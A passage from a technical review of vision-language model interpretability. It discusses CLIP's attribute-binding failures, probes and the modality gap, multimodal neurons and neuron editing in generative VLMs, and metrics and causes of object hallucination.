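All twelve kinds of model in the study scored below chance on the image and group tests. Scores this low suggest a systematic error. A model always fails the image test if it scores one photograph higher than the other with both captions, while random scores would sometimes pass. CLIP scored 0% on the image test when both photographs came from the same series.

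However, Winoground tests more than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. Some examples may need no binding. CLIP's text score was 80.77% on 26 of them, which had short captions such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present".

### Swapped attributes and shuffled words

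*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a larger test with a narrower focus. In its 28,748 attribution cases, a model chooses between captions like "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The 23,937 relation cases swap the two things in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP scored 62% on attribution and 63% on relations, where chance is 50%. BLIP, another image-text model, scored 88% on attribution.

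In the order tests, the model must pick the original caption over four shuffled versions, so chance is 20%. CLIP scored 46% on captions from COCO and 59% on captions from Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. Both scores are more than twice chance, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues' conclusion that the models have little or no preference for correct word order is too strong for CLIP. But a model could do well without using the image much, if its text encoder gave garbled sentences vectors that fit all images poorly.

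To explain these results, the researchers shuffled the words of captions, or the patches of images, and tested how well models could still pick out an image's caption from a large collection. Most models lost little accuracy. During training, too, CLIP can usually match an image to its caption by recognising the words alone, because few captions in a batch contain the same words.

Fine-tuning CLIP on batches that included swapped captions and similar images produced NegCLIP, which scored 71% on attribution and 81% on relations. Because fine-tuning changed CLIP's weights, the improvement doesn't show whether the original vectors already encoded which attribute belonged to which object.

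### Different images with similar vectors

Captions may not be the only problem, because the image encoder can also miss visible differences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2. It called these CLIP-blind pairs and included questions about what differed between the images, such as whether a dog faces left or right. These questions cover many visual details besides binding.

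The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs of images. A VLM gets a pair right only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing between two answers scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. In tests from late 2023, LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% of the pairs right, and only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than chance.

In a second test, CLIP models had to match images with short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of visual detail. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 19.3% on average, and the best of the ten CLIP-type models scored 39.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two kinds of detail: colour and appearance, and an object's state. No model exceeded 26.7% on orientation. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs with CLIP-type encoders, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP (correlation above 0.7), although that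 correlation is based on only nine categories.

If CLIP's encoder causes these failures, adding features from another encoder should reduce them. When DINOv2 supplied 75% of the image feature mixture in the original LLaVA, the model's MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but it became worse at following instructions. Both scores are below chance. A model fails a pair whenever it gives the same answer for both images, so the score may have risen partly because the answers varied more. Combining image tokens from CLIP and DINOv2 raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs, which is weak evidence that CLIP's encoder limits LLaVA-1.5.

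Two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 may also still differ enough for a probe to detect. If both have length 1, they are about 0.32 apart. LLaVA also receives the patch vectors, which could differ more than the final vectors do.

### Probing each encoder separately

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used probes to ask whether CLIP's vectors contain the pairing at all. They made computer-generated pictures of two coloured objects, either simple shapes or animals. For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe to predict its colour from CLIP's image vector and another to predict it from the vector of the caption. The test pictures showed combinations of two coloured objects that were not in the training set. The table gives percentages of correct answers for CLIP ViT-L/14:

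| Test | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right caption over the swapped one | 58 | 50 |
| Probe on image vectors | 96 | 95 |
| Probe on text vectors | 100 | 100 |

There were eight colours, so a blind guess would be right 12% of the time. That baseline is too low for a test of binding, because if a vector recorded only which colours appear in a picture of two shapes, a probe could guess between those colours and be right about 56% of the time (the shapes share a colour in one combination out of eight).

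The researchers therefore trained control encoders from scratch to name the colours present, without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images of shapes, far below CLIP's 96%, and 85% for their captions. The result for text is less informative, because probes could still detect most of the pairings in an encoder whose training did not require it to learn them.

As the number of shapes in a picture grew, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% for images but stayed above 80% for text. In another test, a probe had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Every picture contained red objects and spheres, so only the combination distinguished pictures with the target. The probe was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP stayed at chance when it compared the images with captions. Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier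 work in which LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on this kind of search, so a VLM may also fail to use information that its image encoder provides.

### How the comparison loses the pairing

A probe can find the pairing in both vectors even if CLIP's score ignores it, because the two encoders may represent it along different directions. In an example with invented numbers, each vector has three entries. The first represents the words or things present, the second represents the pairing in images, and the third represents the pairing in texts:

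| Input | Vector | Dot product with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a red cube and a blue sphere | (1, 0.3, 0) | |
| "a red cube and a blue sphere" | (1, 0, 0.3) | 1 |
| "a blue cube and a red sphere" | (1, 0, −0.3) | 1 |

An image probe can read the second entry and a text probe can read the third, but the dot product never multiplies these two entries together. A matrix that moves the texts' third entry into second place changes the scores to 1.09 for the right caption and 0.91 for the wrong one.

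Koishigarina and colleagues tested this idea with a method called LABCLIP. It leaves CLIP unchanged and learns a matrix A for the text vectors, so that the score becomes

$$s(I,t)=\langle v_I,\,A\,v_t\rangle$$

They trained A on batches that included swapped captions. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% for shapes and from 50% to 94% for animals. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image and text probes was 0.20 for shapes and 0.09 for animals, so the encoders represented the pairing along mostly different directions, as in the example. Multiplying the text vectors by A raised the similarity to 0.75 for shapes and 0.65 for animals.

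On photographs, the improvement was uneven. These are percentages for ViT-B/32, with NegCLIP and LABCLIP both trained on COCO:

| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP | LABCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO attribution | 50 | 63 | 71 | 69 |
| ARO relation | 50 | 63 | 81 | 82 |
| ARO order, Flickr30k | 20 | 60 | 91 | 84 |
| ARO order, COCO | 20 | 48 | 86 | 81 |
| ImageNet classification | 0.1 | 56 | 53 | 46 |

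Attribution, the test most similar to the coloured shapes, improved by only six points. For real photographs, CLIP's vectors may contain less information about which attribute belongs to which object, or a single matrix may not be able to extract it. LABCLIP also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by ten points.

The matrix doesn't seem to learn a general rule for binding either. In the main experiment, every colour had appeared with every shape in the training set. On another dataset, where pairs such as "brown cube" never appeared in training, LABCLIP was right only 1.29% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned CLIP only 0.25%. CLIP may represent "red cube" and "blue cube" as separate concepts, which would let probes succeed even if CLIP had no general way to attach a colour to an object.

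Training A without swapped captions worked just as well for shapes, but on photographs it left the relation score at 59%. There are so few shapes and colours that many captions in a batch use similar words even without the swaps, which is rare with ordinary captions. This supports the explanation by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that CLIP's training seldom rewards attention to the pairing.

### The gap between image and text vectors

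SpLiCE and SITH both have to correct for the separation between CLIP's image and text vectors. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this the modality gap. They measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector for 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO:

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\Big\|=0.82$$

Here x_i and y_i are the image and text vectors, scaled to length 1. For comparison, two such vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart.

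Liang and colleagues trace the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings to the start of training. Even with random weights, an encoder maps very different inputs to similar directions, so its embeddings lie in a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between two images' embeddings was 0.99. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so their cones differ, and contrastive training keeps them apart.

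Other researchers dispute this account. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) trained a model without the proposed causes, including the separate cones, and still found a gap, which it attributes to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including too little training, mismatched pairs and biased information in the training data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in many CLIP-like models.

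The gap might seem to explain the binding failure, but a constant offset between images and texts can't do so by itself. Adding the same vector d to every text vector gives

$$\langle v_I,\,v_t+d\rangle=\langle v_I,v_t\rangle+\langle v_I,d\rangle$$

The last term is the same for both captions, so the ranking doesn't change (apart from small effects of rescaling the vectors to length 1). Consistent with this, LABCLIP narrowed the gap for COCO and the animals but widened it slightly for the shapes, where binding also improved greatly.

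The gap between image and text vectors shows that a caption can be the best match for an image without having nearly the same vector. Training compares scores, so it can succeed even when the two encoders represent a matching image and caption differently. Closing the gap doesn't necessarily help. Liang and colleagues found that widening it could improve zero-shot accuracy on some tasks, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites experiments in which narrowing it after training lowered performance.

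### Matching caption words to image regions

An ordinary heatmap shows which parts of an image raise its score with a caption, but not which words those parts match. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that assigns a share of the score to each pair of a word and an image region.

The method compares the image a with a black image r_a, and the caption b with a text r_b made only of padding, tokens that carry no meaning. It changes the black image into the real one in small steps, and at each step calculates how every input feature affects the image vector. The average of these effects is a matrix J^a. The same procedure for the text gives J^b. The contribution of image feature i together with text feature j is then

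$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

where k runs over the dimensions of the joint embedding space. Adding up the features within each image patch and each text token gives one number per patch and token. All these numbers together approximately equal the image-caption score, provided that the black image and the empty text score close to zero.

Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models match objects named in a caption with the right regions of the image, and that mismatched objects lower the similarity score. This ability varied widely between kinds of object and weakened on images unlike the training data. Typical errors involved unusual scenes and objects that often appear together. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* presents another method, based on game theory, for explaining interactions between captions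 and images.

Matching the word "cube" to the cube is easier than binding, because it doesn't require knowing the cube's colour. The contributions must also add up to roughly CLIP's score, so if the correct and swapped captions score the same, their contributions have about the same total, even if a heatmap for "red" highlights the correct object.

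## Multimodal neurons in models that generate text from images

Since 2023, several studies have looked for single neurons in generative VLMs that link image tokens to related words in the output, for example by making the word "horse" more likely when the model describes a picture of a horse. These multimodal neurons sit in the MLP layers of the language model. The term means something different for CLIP, whose multimodal neurons sit in the image encoder and respond to both pictures and written words.

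### A language model trained only on text

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a system that connects BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. GPT-J's weights stayed fixed when the two were joined, and only the linear layer between them was trained on images with captions. This layer turns each of 196 patch vectors into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size GPT-J uses for words. GPT-J receives these vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues with a caption.

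Schwettmann and colleagues compare this to a question William Molyneux put to the philosopher John Locke in 1688, which was whether a blind person who gained sight would immediately recognise objects known only by touch. Using BEIT as the encoder also rules out the explanation that part of the translation into language happened before GPT-J received any input. With CLIP, that could have happened, because CLIP's image vectors already reflect training on captions.

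### Finding the neurons and decoding them

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. To find the neurons that matter for a caption, the researchers took its first noun, c, and calculated an attribution score for every neuron k on every image patch p:

$$g_{k,c}=Z_p^k\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z_p^k}$$

Here Z is the neuron's value before the non-linearity, and y^c is the score from which GPT-J calculates the probability of the noun. Suppose Z is 2, and raising it by 0.1 would raise the score for "horse" by 0.005. The derivative is then 0.05 and the attribution is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which is roughly how much the score would fall if Z dropped to zero. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with Z, and the researchers call it a rough heuristic. It is fast because a single backward pass covers all the neurons.

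To find out what a neuron contributes, the researchers multiplied the direction it writes to the residual stream by the matrix that turns GPT-J's final vector into word scores, then listed the ten tokens with the highest scores. For a neuron in layer 14 that detects horses, these include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". This decoding skips every layer between the neuron and the output, so it shows which words the direction would make more likely if later layers didn't change it.

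Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image, about half passed an interpretability filter, which required at least seven of a neuron's ten decoded tokens to be English words of three or more letters. The filter doesn't check whether the words relate to each other or to the image. The unfiltered lists also contain neurons that rank highly for very different pictures. One neuron in layer 9, which decodes to pieces of text such as "lihood" and "Advertisements", ranks among the top 20 for pictures whose other top neurons decode to food, tennis and rivers. It may well affect those captions, but it doesn't translate a particular concept.

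Schwettmann and colleagues also tested whether the neurons are selective. For 12 kinds of object, the neurons' activations matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects better than random neurons from the same layers did. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they also selected the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the top scorers and measured their activations on new images. The neurons for each class were most active on images of that class. This is better evidence of selectivity than the outlines, because a neuron that responds to any prominent object could match the outlines but wouldn't favor one class.

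### Does the projector produce words?

If the linear layer translated pictures into language, its output vectors should lie near the vectors of suitable words. The researchers compared the five tokens closest to each projected patch vector with the image and its human-written captions. For one patch in a picture of a snowboarder, the closest tokens were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets".

They used two measures for the comparison. CLIPScore is based on CLIP's similarity between an image and a text, and BERTScore compares the text with the human captions. The averages cover 1,000 photographs from COCO:

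| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | 0.329 |
| Tokens nearest to projected patches | 19.17 | 0.329 |
| Decoded neurons, paired with the wrong images | 21.74 | 0.363 |
| Decoded neurons, paired with the right images | 23.43 | 0.385 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.525 |
| Nouns from the human captions | 27.89 | 0.447 |

The projected patches did no better than random vectors. The decoded neurons did better than the same neurons paired with the wrong images, but by a modest 1.7 points of CLIPScore. The neuron and patch scores can't be compared because the neuron scores use the best match for each image, while the patch scores are averages.

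Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation into words happens inside the transformer. The projected vectors must contain information about the objects, since GPT-J has no other source for it. The test shows only that this information isn't encoded as closeness to the vectors of individual words. A probe trained on the projected vectors might easily recognise a horse, just as probes found colour pairings in CLIP's vectors that the comparison with captions missed.

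### Removing concepts from captions

To test whether the neurons affect the caption, the researchers ablated them in order of their attribution scores. After 6,400 neurons, about 1.4% of the total, the probability of the original noun had fallen by 80% on average. Ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. These are three of the captions GPT-J wrote as more top-scoring neurons were removed:

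| Neurons ablated | First image | Second image | Third image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | the bridge at night | a man surfing on a wave |
| 50 | a dog and a cat | the bridge | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | the bridge | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| 800 | a tiger and a tiger | the bridge | a man in a kayak |
| 6,400 | a tiger | the night | a girl in the water |

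Removing random neurons never changed any of the three captions. The captions stayed grammatical under ablation, so the damage wasn't general. But the concept that disappeared was not always the intended one. The researchers had ranked the neurons for the second image by their effect on "bridge", but removing the top 50 deleted "at night", and "bridge" was still in the caption after they had removed 1,600. When they removed only neurons that had passed the interpretability filter, removing the first 50 changed the caption to "the street at night", which is much closer to removing one concept.

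Random neurons are a weak control. Many are probably almost inactive on any given image, while the top-scoring neurons were selected for their predicted effect on this noun. The 80% drop therefore confirms that the attribution scores work. A better test of whether a neuron is specific to one concept would compare it with neurons that are equally active, or that score highly for a different word in the same caption.

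### Neurons that write nouns

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for such neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They scored each neuron at the moment the model is about to write a noun t:

$$s_{k,t}=a_k\,\langle w_k,u_t\rangle$$

Here a_k is the neuron's activation at the last position before the noun, w_k is the direction it writes, and u_t is the vector the model uses to score the noun. The expression gives the neuron's direct effect on the noun. For an image of a church, the top neuron in LLaVA decodes to "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". Another neuron decodes to "religious" and "Catholic".

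Pan and colleagues found their neurons mainly in the higher layers of the language models, whereas most of those in GPT-J were between layers 5 and 10. (*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) places the GPT-J neurons in the "deeper layers", but they are deep only in comparison with the projector.) The two scores probably explain much of the difference in layers. A neuron that acts on an image patch can influence the caption only if attention in a later layer carries its signal to the text. The last layer has no later layer to carry the signal, so the gradient score favours earlier neurons. The direct-effect score ignores everything a neuron does through later layers, so it favours neurons near the output. For example, an early neuron might detect the horse and a late one write "horse", in which case the gradient score would find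 the early neuron and the direct-effect score the late one.

Pan and colleagues report that their method finds neurons whose decoded words fit the noun better than those found with the gradient score. In LLaVA, the average similarity was 0.79 with their method and 0.65 with the gradient score. But their score already includes the match between the neuron's direction and the noun, so the neurons it selects are bound to decode to similar words. Their test of specificity has the same problem. In LLaVA, neurons contributed an average of 2.333 to ten related words and 0.014 to random ones, but the "related" words were the ones each neuron supports most.

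Two other tests depend less on this choice. In LLaVA, the selected neurons were active mainly on the part of the image showing the object, although the score uses only the position before the noun. Five images with the same noun shared more than 20% of their top 100 neurons in LLaVA, and mostly more than 40% in InstructBLIP. Some overlap is inevitable, because the match between a neuron's direction and the noun is the same for every image.

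### Changing a noun through a few neurons

Pan and colleagues then added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun. LLaVA had described one image as "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". After they added noise to the neurons for "sky", the caption was still fluent but no longer mentioned the sky. Adding noise to the neurons for "tree" or "branches" produced gibberish. Adding the same noise to five random neurons did not change the caption.

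This control is flawed because random neurons are usually less active than neurons with high scores. The model multiplies a neuron's output weights by its activation, so adding noise to those weights has little effect when the neuron is barely active. Adding noise to five neurons that don't support the noun but are as active as the high-scoring ones might have caused damage too.

Targeted editing gives better evidence. For a source word t₀ and a new word t₁, the researchers adjusted each selected neuron's direction w by a small amount Δw to minimise

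$$a_k\big(\langle w_k+\Delta w,\,u_{t_0}\rangle-\langle w_k+\Delta w,\,u_{t_1}\rangle\big)+\beta\,\|\Delta w\|_2$$

The first part makes the neuron favour the new word over the old one, and the second keeps the change small. The calculation needs only activations the model has already produced. After an edit from "bird" to "cat", LLaVA described a bird on a beach as "a cat walking on the beach near the water". The edit also worked on a second picture of a bird, and a picture of a waterfall with no birds kept its original caption.

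These neurons clearly influence which noun the model writes, but it is less clear whether editing them changes how the model represents the picture earlier on. When Pan and colleagues changed "cat" to "clock", InstructBLIP wrote "a white clock sleeping in a tree". The verb still fits the cat, so information about the animal evidently reached the caption by another route. LLaVA sometimes adapted the rest of the sentence, as in "a white iPhone lying on a tree stump", but that could be because it had just written "iPhone". The researchers give examples of edits but no success rate, and they don't report whether an edited model also confuses the words when there is no image. If it does, the neurons may be ordinary word neurons that images can also activate.

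Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, developed another attribution method and likewise used it to edit a model. They too report neurons that are sensitive to meaning and stay the same across modalities.

### Sorting neurons by the tokens they respond to

A search that starts from a noun finds only neurons that support nouns. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) instead classified all 352,256 MLP neurons in the language model of LLaVA-1.5. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 50 examples that activated it most. They scaled each neuron's activations to a maximum of 10.

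An example counts as visual if more than four image tokens exceed 2, and as text if more than two text tokens exceed 3. If it passes both tests it is multimodal, and if it passes neither it is unknown. The shares of the four kinds among a neuron's 50 examples serve as the probabilities that the neuron belongs to each type. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which one type had a probability above 80%, for LLaVA-1.5 and for the newer InternVL 2.5:

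| Model | Visual | Text | Multimodal | Unknown | No clear type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 5.4 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 69.2 |
| InternVL 2.5 (8B) | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 12.8 | 69.5 |

Most neurons therefore have no clear type. They vary along a continuous range, and the size of each category depends on the cutoffs Xu and colleagues chose. They didn't report results for other cutoffs. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to the word "lamp" and reaches 2.1 on five image patches that show a lamp. It counts as multimodal for that example, but if it reached only 1.9 on those patches, it would count as a text neuron. The five patches cover less than 1% of the picture, since LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 image tokens.

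The "unknown" label can also mislead, because some of these neurons may be very selective. Xu and colleagues describe them as weakly active, but the scaling gives every neuron a maximum activation of 10. A neuron that responds strongly to a single word in each description would fail both tests because too few tokens pass the cutoff.

The researchers tested this category by removing unknown neurons from LLaVA-1.5 and measuring its accuracy on 1,000 questions about images, as judged by GPT-4:

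| Share of neurons removed | Unknown neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 3.2% | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| 6.4% | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| 10.2% | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| 14.6% | 58.9 | 54.3 |

Unknown neurons matter less than the average neuron, but the model does use them. Xu and colleagues did not run the same removal test on the visual, text or multimodal neurons, so those labels describe what the neurons respond to but not what they do. In both VLMs, the clearest visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and the clearest multimodal neurons were most common in the higher layers.

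### Automatic explanations

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe what each neuron responds to, giving it five of the neuron's top examples with the active parts of each image made more visible than the rest. GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to "things related to lamps", but without this highlighting it described the same neuron as responding to indoor settings, because all five images showed rooms.

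To score a description, the researchers used it to predict the neuron's activations on other examples. GPT-4o predicted the activations on words, and Grounded SAM 2, a program that outlines objects named in a text, predicted which patches would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. For 800 clear cases of each type in LLaVA-1.5, the averages were:

| Neuron type | Description based on top examples | Description based on random examples |
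|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |

The descriptions leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained, even for the neurons that were easiest to classify. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in activations, and one of 0.16 for less than 3%. The scores were slightly lower in InternVL 2.5. For visual neurons, descriptions based on top examples did hardly better than those based on random examples, so some of the correlation may reflect something general, such as neurons being more active on prominent objects. The outlines also only mark whether each part of an image is inside or outside an object, so even a correct description couldn't predict how strongly a neuron responds within it.

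Multimodal neurons can also be polysemantic. One in LLaVA-1.5 responded to both doughnuts and carrots.

### Neurons for particular kinds of image

Other researchers have looked for neurons that specialise in a type of input instead of an object. *MINER* (2024) concerns neurons specific to one modality. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, compared five domains: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving and aerial photographs. For each neuron they measured how often it was active in each domain, converted the five rates into shares p₁ to p₅ that sum to one, and calculated the entropy:

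$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{5}p_j\log p_j$$

A neuron active in only one domain has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in all five has an entropy of log 5, about 1.61. Huo and colleagues classified the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as "domain-specific". The distribution of these neurons can be informative, but their total number is not a finding, because this cutoff would produce them in any network. In the language model of LLaVA-NeXT, 2,120 neurons were specific to aerial photographs and 683 to everyday scenes.

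Switching off a domain's neurons throughout LLaVA-NeXT lowered accuracy on aerial photographs from 42.5% to 38.5%, the largest drop in the study. The score on documents fell from 59.2 to 57.0, while the score on driving rose from 20.6 to 24.2. Huo and colleagues didn't report accuracy with random neurons switched off, and small changes may be noise. Switching off only the domain's neurons in the projector left the model's final hidden states unchanged to the precision reported, but the driving score still rose to 24.2.

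The change in those hidden states shows which part of the model is responsible. For aerial photographs, switching off the selected neurons in the image encoder changed the hidden states by 49.9%, while switching off those in the language model changed them by only 0.02%. Switching off the same number of random neurons from all parts of the model changed them by 32.8%. This is a poor baseline for the language model, because much of the change could come from neurons in the encoder. Still, 0.02% is so small that the selected neurons in the language model can hardly be essential for processing aerial photographs.

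Huo and colleagues conclude that vision-language models fail to make full use of domain-specific information, but the models may instead hold the same information in many other neurons. A neuron can also respond almost only to aerial photographs without being important for answering questions about them.

### Features learned from text that respond to images

Like neurons, the latents learned by sparse autoencoders can link pictures to words. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. They used only text for this training, but some of the latents responded to both text about a thing and images of it. For example, one latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of the bridge.

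The autoencoder was never trained on activations from images, so it could not have created a latent to fit them. The model must therefore represent the written name and the photograph partly along the same direction. The researchers fixed that direction before testing it on images, which avoids the main problem with sorting neurons by cutoffs. But the result concerns selected latents and doesn't show what share of the dictionary carries over from text to images. In the GPT-J experiment, the language model itself had been trained only on text, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet had presumably learned from images before anyone trained the autoencoder.

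### Newer models

The GPT-J system used a linear projector and a fixed language model, so any translation that a linear map couldn't perform had to happen in layers trained on text. Newer VLMs often lack this restriction. InternVL 2.5's developers trained all its parts together in one stage, and Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder is also trained along with its language model. In such systems, the encoder or projector could learn to produce vectors that are already closer to words. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison between projected patches and random vectors, so the evidence for where the translation happens comes from one unusual system.

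InternVL 2.5 is the newest model in these neuron studies. Its multimodal neurons are concentrated in the higher layers, as in LLaVA-1.5, but its proportions of visual and text neurons are very different. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because its developers put more emphasis on visual data, including video and multiple images. The same cutoffs may also work differently in the two models, because it is easier to reach five active image tokens when a model divides an image into more tokens.

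## Predicting hallucinated objects from internal signals

A VLM that describes a picture of a kitchen may mention a refrigerator that isn't there. This error, called object hallucination, can start in the image encoder, which may miss visible details, as it does with CLIP-blind image pairs, or in the language model, which may add objects that usually accompany those it has already named. Some researchers have looked for its sources by changing how models are built and trained, while others look for warning signs in the activations of trained models.

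### Measuring object hallucination

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the most common measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), in 2018. It has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

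A program looks for object words in each caption and compares them with the objects people marked in the image. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used the 80 object categories of COCO and a list of synonyms, so that "puppy" and "chihuahua" both count as a dog.

Suppose a model writes "A puppy sleeps on a couch next to a cat, near a table with a cup and a book, in front of red curtains", but the picture shows only the dog, the couch, the table and the book. The program finds six objects, and two of them (the cat and the cup) are hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 2/6, or 33%. If a second caption mentions four objects and all are correct, CHAIR_i for both captions together is 2/10, or 20%, and CHAIR_s is 1/2, or 50%. Deleting the cat from the first caption would lower CHAIR_i to 1/9, about 11%, but CHAIR_s would still be 50%.

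CHAIR doesn't count the curtains because COCO has no category for them. It also ignores wrong colours and wrong relations between objects, and it can misread a word. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) excludes "orange" because the word often referred to the colour. Longer captions are also more likely to contain an error. If 5% of mentioned objects are wrong and the errors are independent, about 10% of captions with two objects contain an error, compared with 40% of captions with ten. A model can therefore improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

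POPE, a benchmark from 2023, instead asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The answers are easy to score, but they don't show which objects the model would mention unprompted. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 with both measures. On POPE's COCO questions, 94.0% of the model's "yes" answers were correct, and it said "yes" for 78.7% of the objects that were present. Assuming half the questions were about absent objects, which fits its overall accuracy of 86.8%, it wrongly said "yes" to about 5% of those. Yet 51.6% of its detailed captions contained at least one hallucinated object.

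### How image features and training affect hallucination

Dai and colleagues first measured hallucination in existing captioning models. On COCO, between 8% and 14% of captions contained a hallucinated object. On NoCaps, which has many objects that COCO lacks, between 10% and 32% did.

Captions that score well on standard measures can contain more hallucinations. Captioning models commonly go through a last stage of reinforcement learning that rewards captions for resembling human ones, as measured by CIDEr. For VinVL Base, this training raised the CIDEr score on COCO from 129.3 to 140.4, but it also raised CHAIR_s from 10.0% to 10.9% on COCO and from 21.2% to 32.1% on NoCaps. A larger model, OFA, hallucinated slightly less on COCO after this training but more on NoCaps. Dai and colleagues suggest that the reward encourages models to add plausible details.

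To study the image encoder separately, they connected different encoders to the same text decoder and trained each combination on COCO captions. These are the percentages of captions with a hallucinated object:

| Image encoder | Parameters (millions) | COCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x4 | 83 | 19.1 | 49.9 |
| CLIP RN50x16 | 160 | 15.8 | 45.2 |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 401 | 13.2 | 36.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 84 | 17.9 | 46.8 |
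| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 82 | 14.7 | 42.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 290 | 11.6 | 33.5 |
| Object detector (ResNeXt-152) | 60 | 12.9 | 41.1 |

The clearest comparison is between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which have the same design and nearly the same size. The smaller patches in ViT-B/16 reduced hallucination by 3.2 points on COCO and 4.5 on NoCaps, so part of the hallucination comes from how coarsely the encoder divides the image. Dai and colleagues also conclude that vision transformers lead to less hallucination than ResNets, but the evidence for that is thinner, because ViT-B/16 and RN50x16 produced captions with similar CIDEr scores and differed by only 1.1 points in hallucination on COCO.

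They then gave the ViT-L/14 model extra training before it learned to write COCO captions:

| Extra training | COCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 33.5 |
| Matching images with captions (contrastive) | 11.7 | 33.8 |
| Writing captions | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| Writing captions and filling in object words | 9.0 | 13.1 |
| Writing short captions of single details | 9.8 | 13.9 |

The contrastive training, similar to CLIP's own, made no difference. Dai and colleagues suspect that it trains a model to match whole images with whole captions but not individual words with image patches. However, the encoder had already learned this way from 400 million pairs, and the extra training used only 3 million, so the experiment is weak evidence about contrastive training in general.

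Training on caption writing helped most on NoCaps. The text decoder came from BERT, which had learned only from text, so it probably benefited from descriptions of many more kinds of object. The short Visual Genome captions also led the model to mention fewer objects, 0.24 fewer per caption on NoCaps, which can lower CHAIR by itself.

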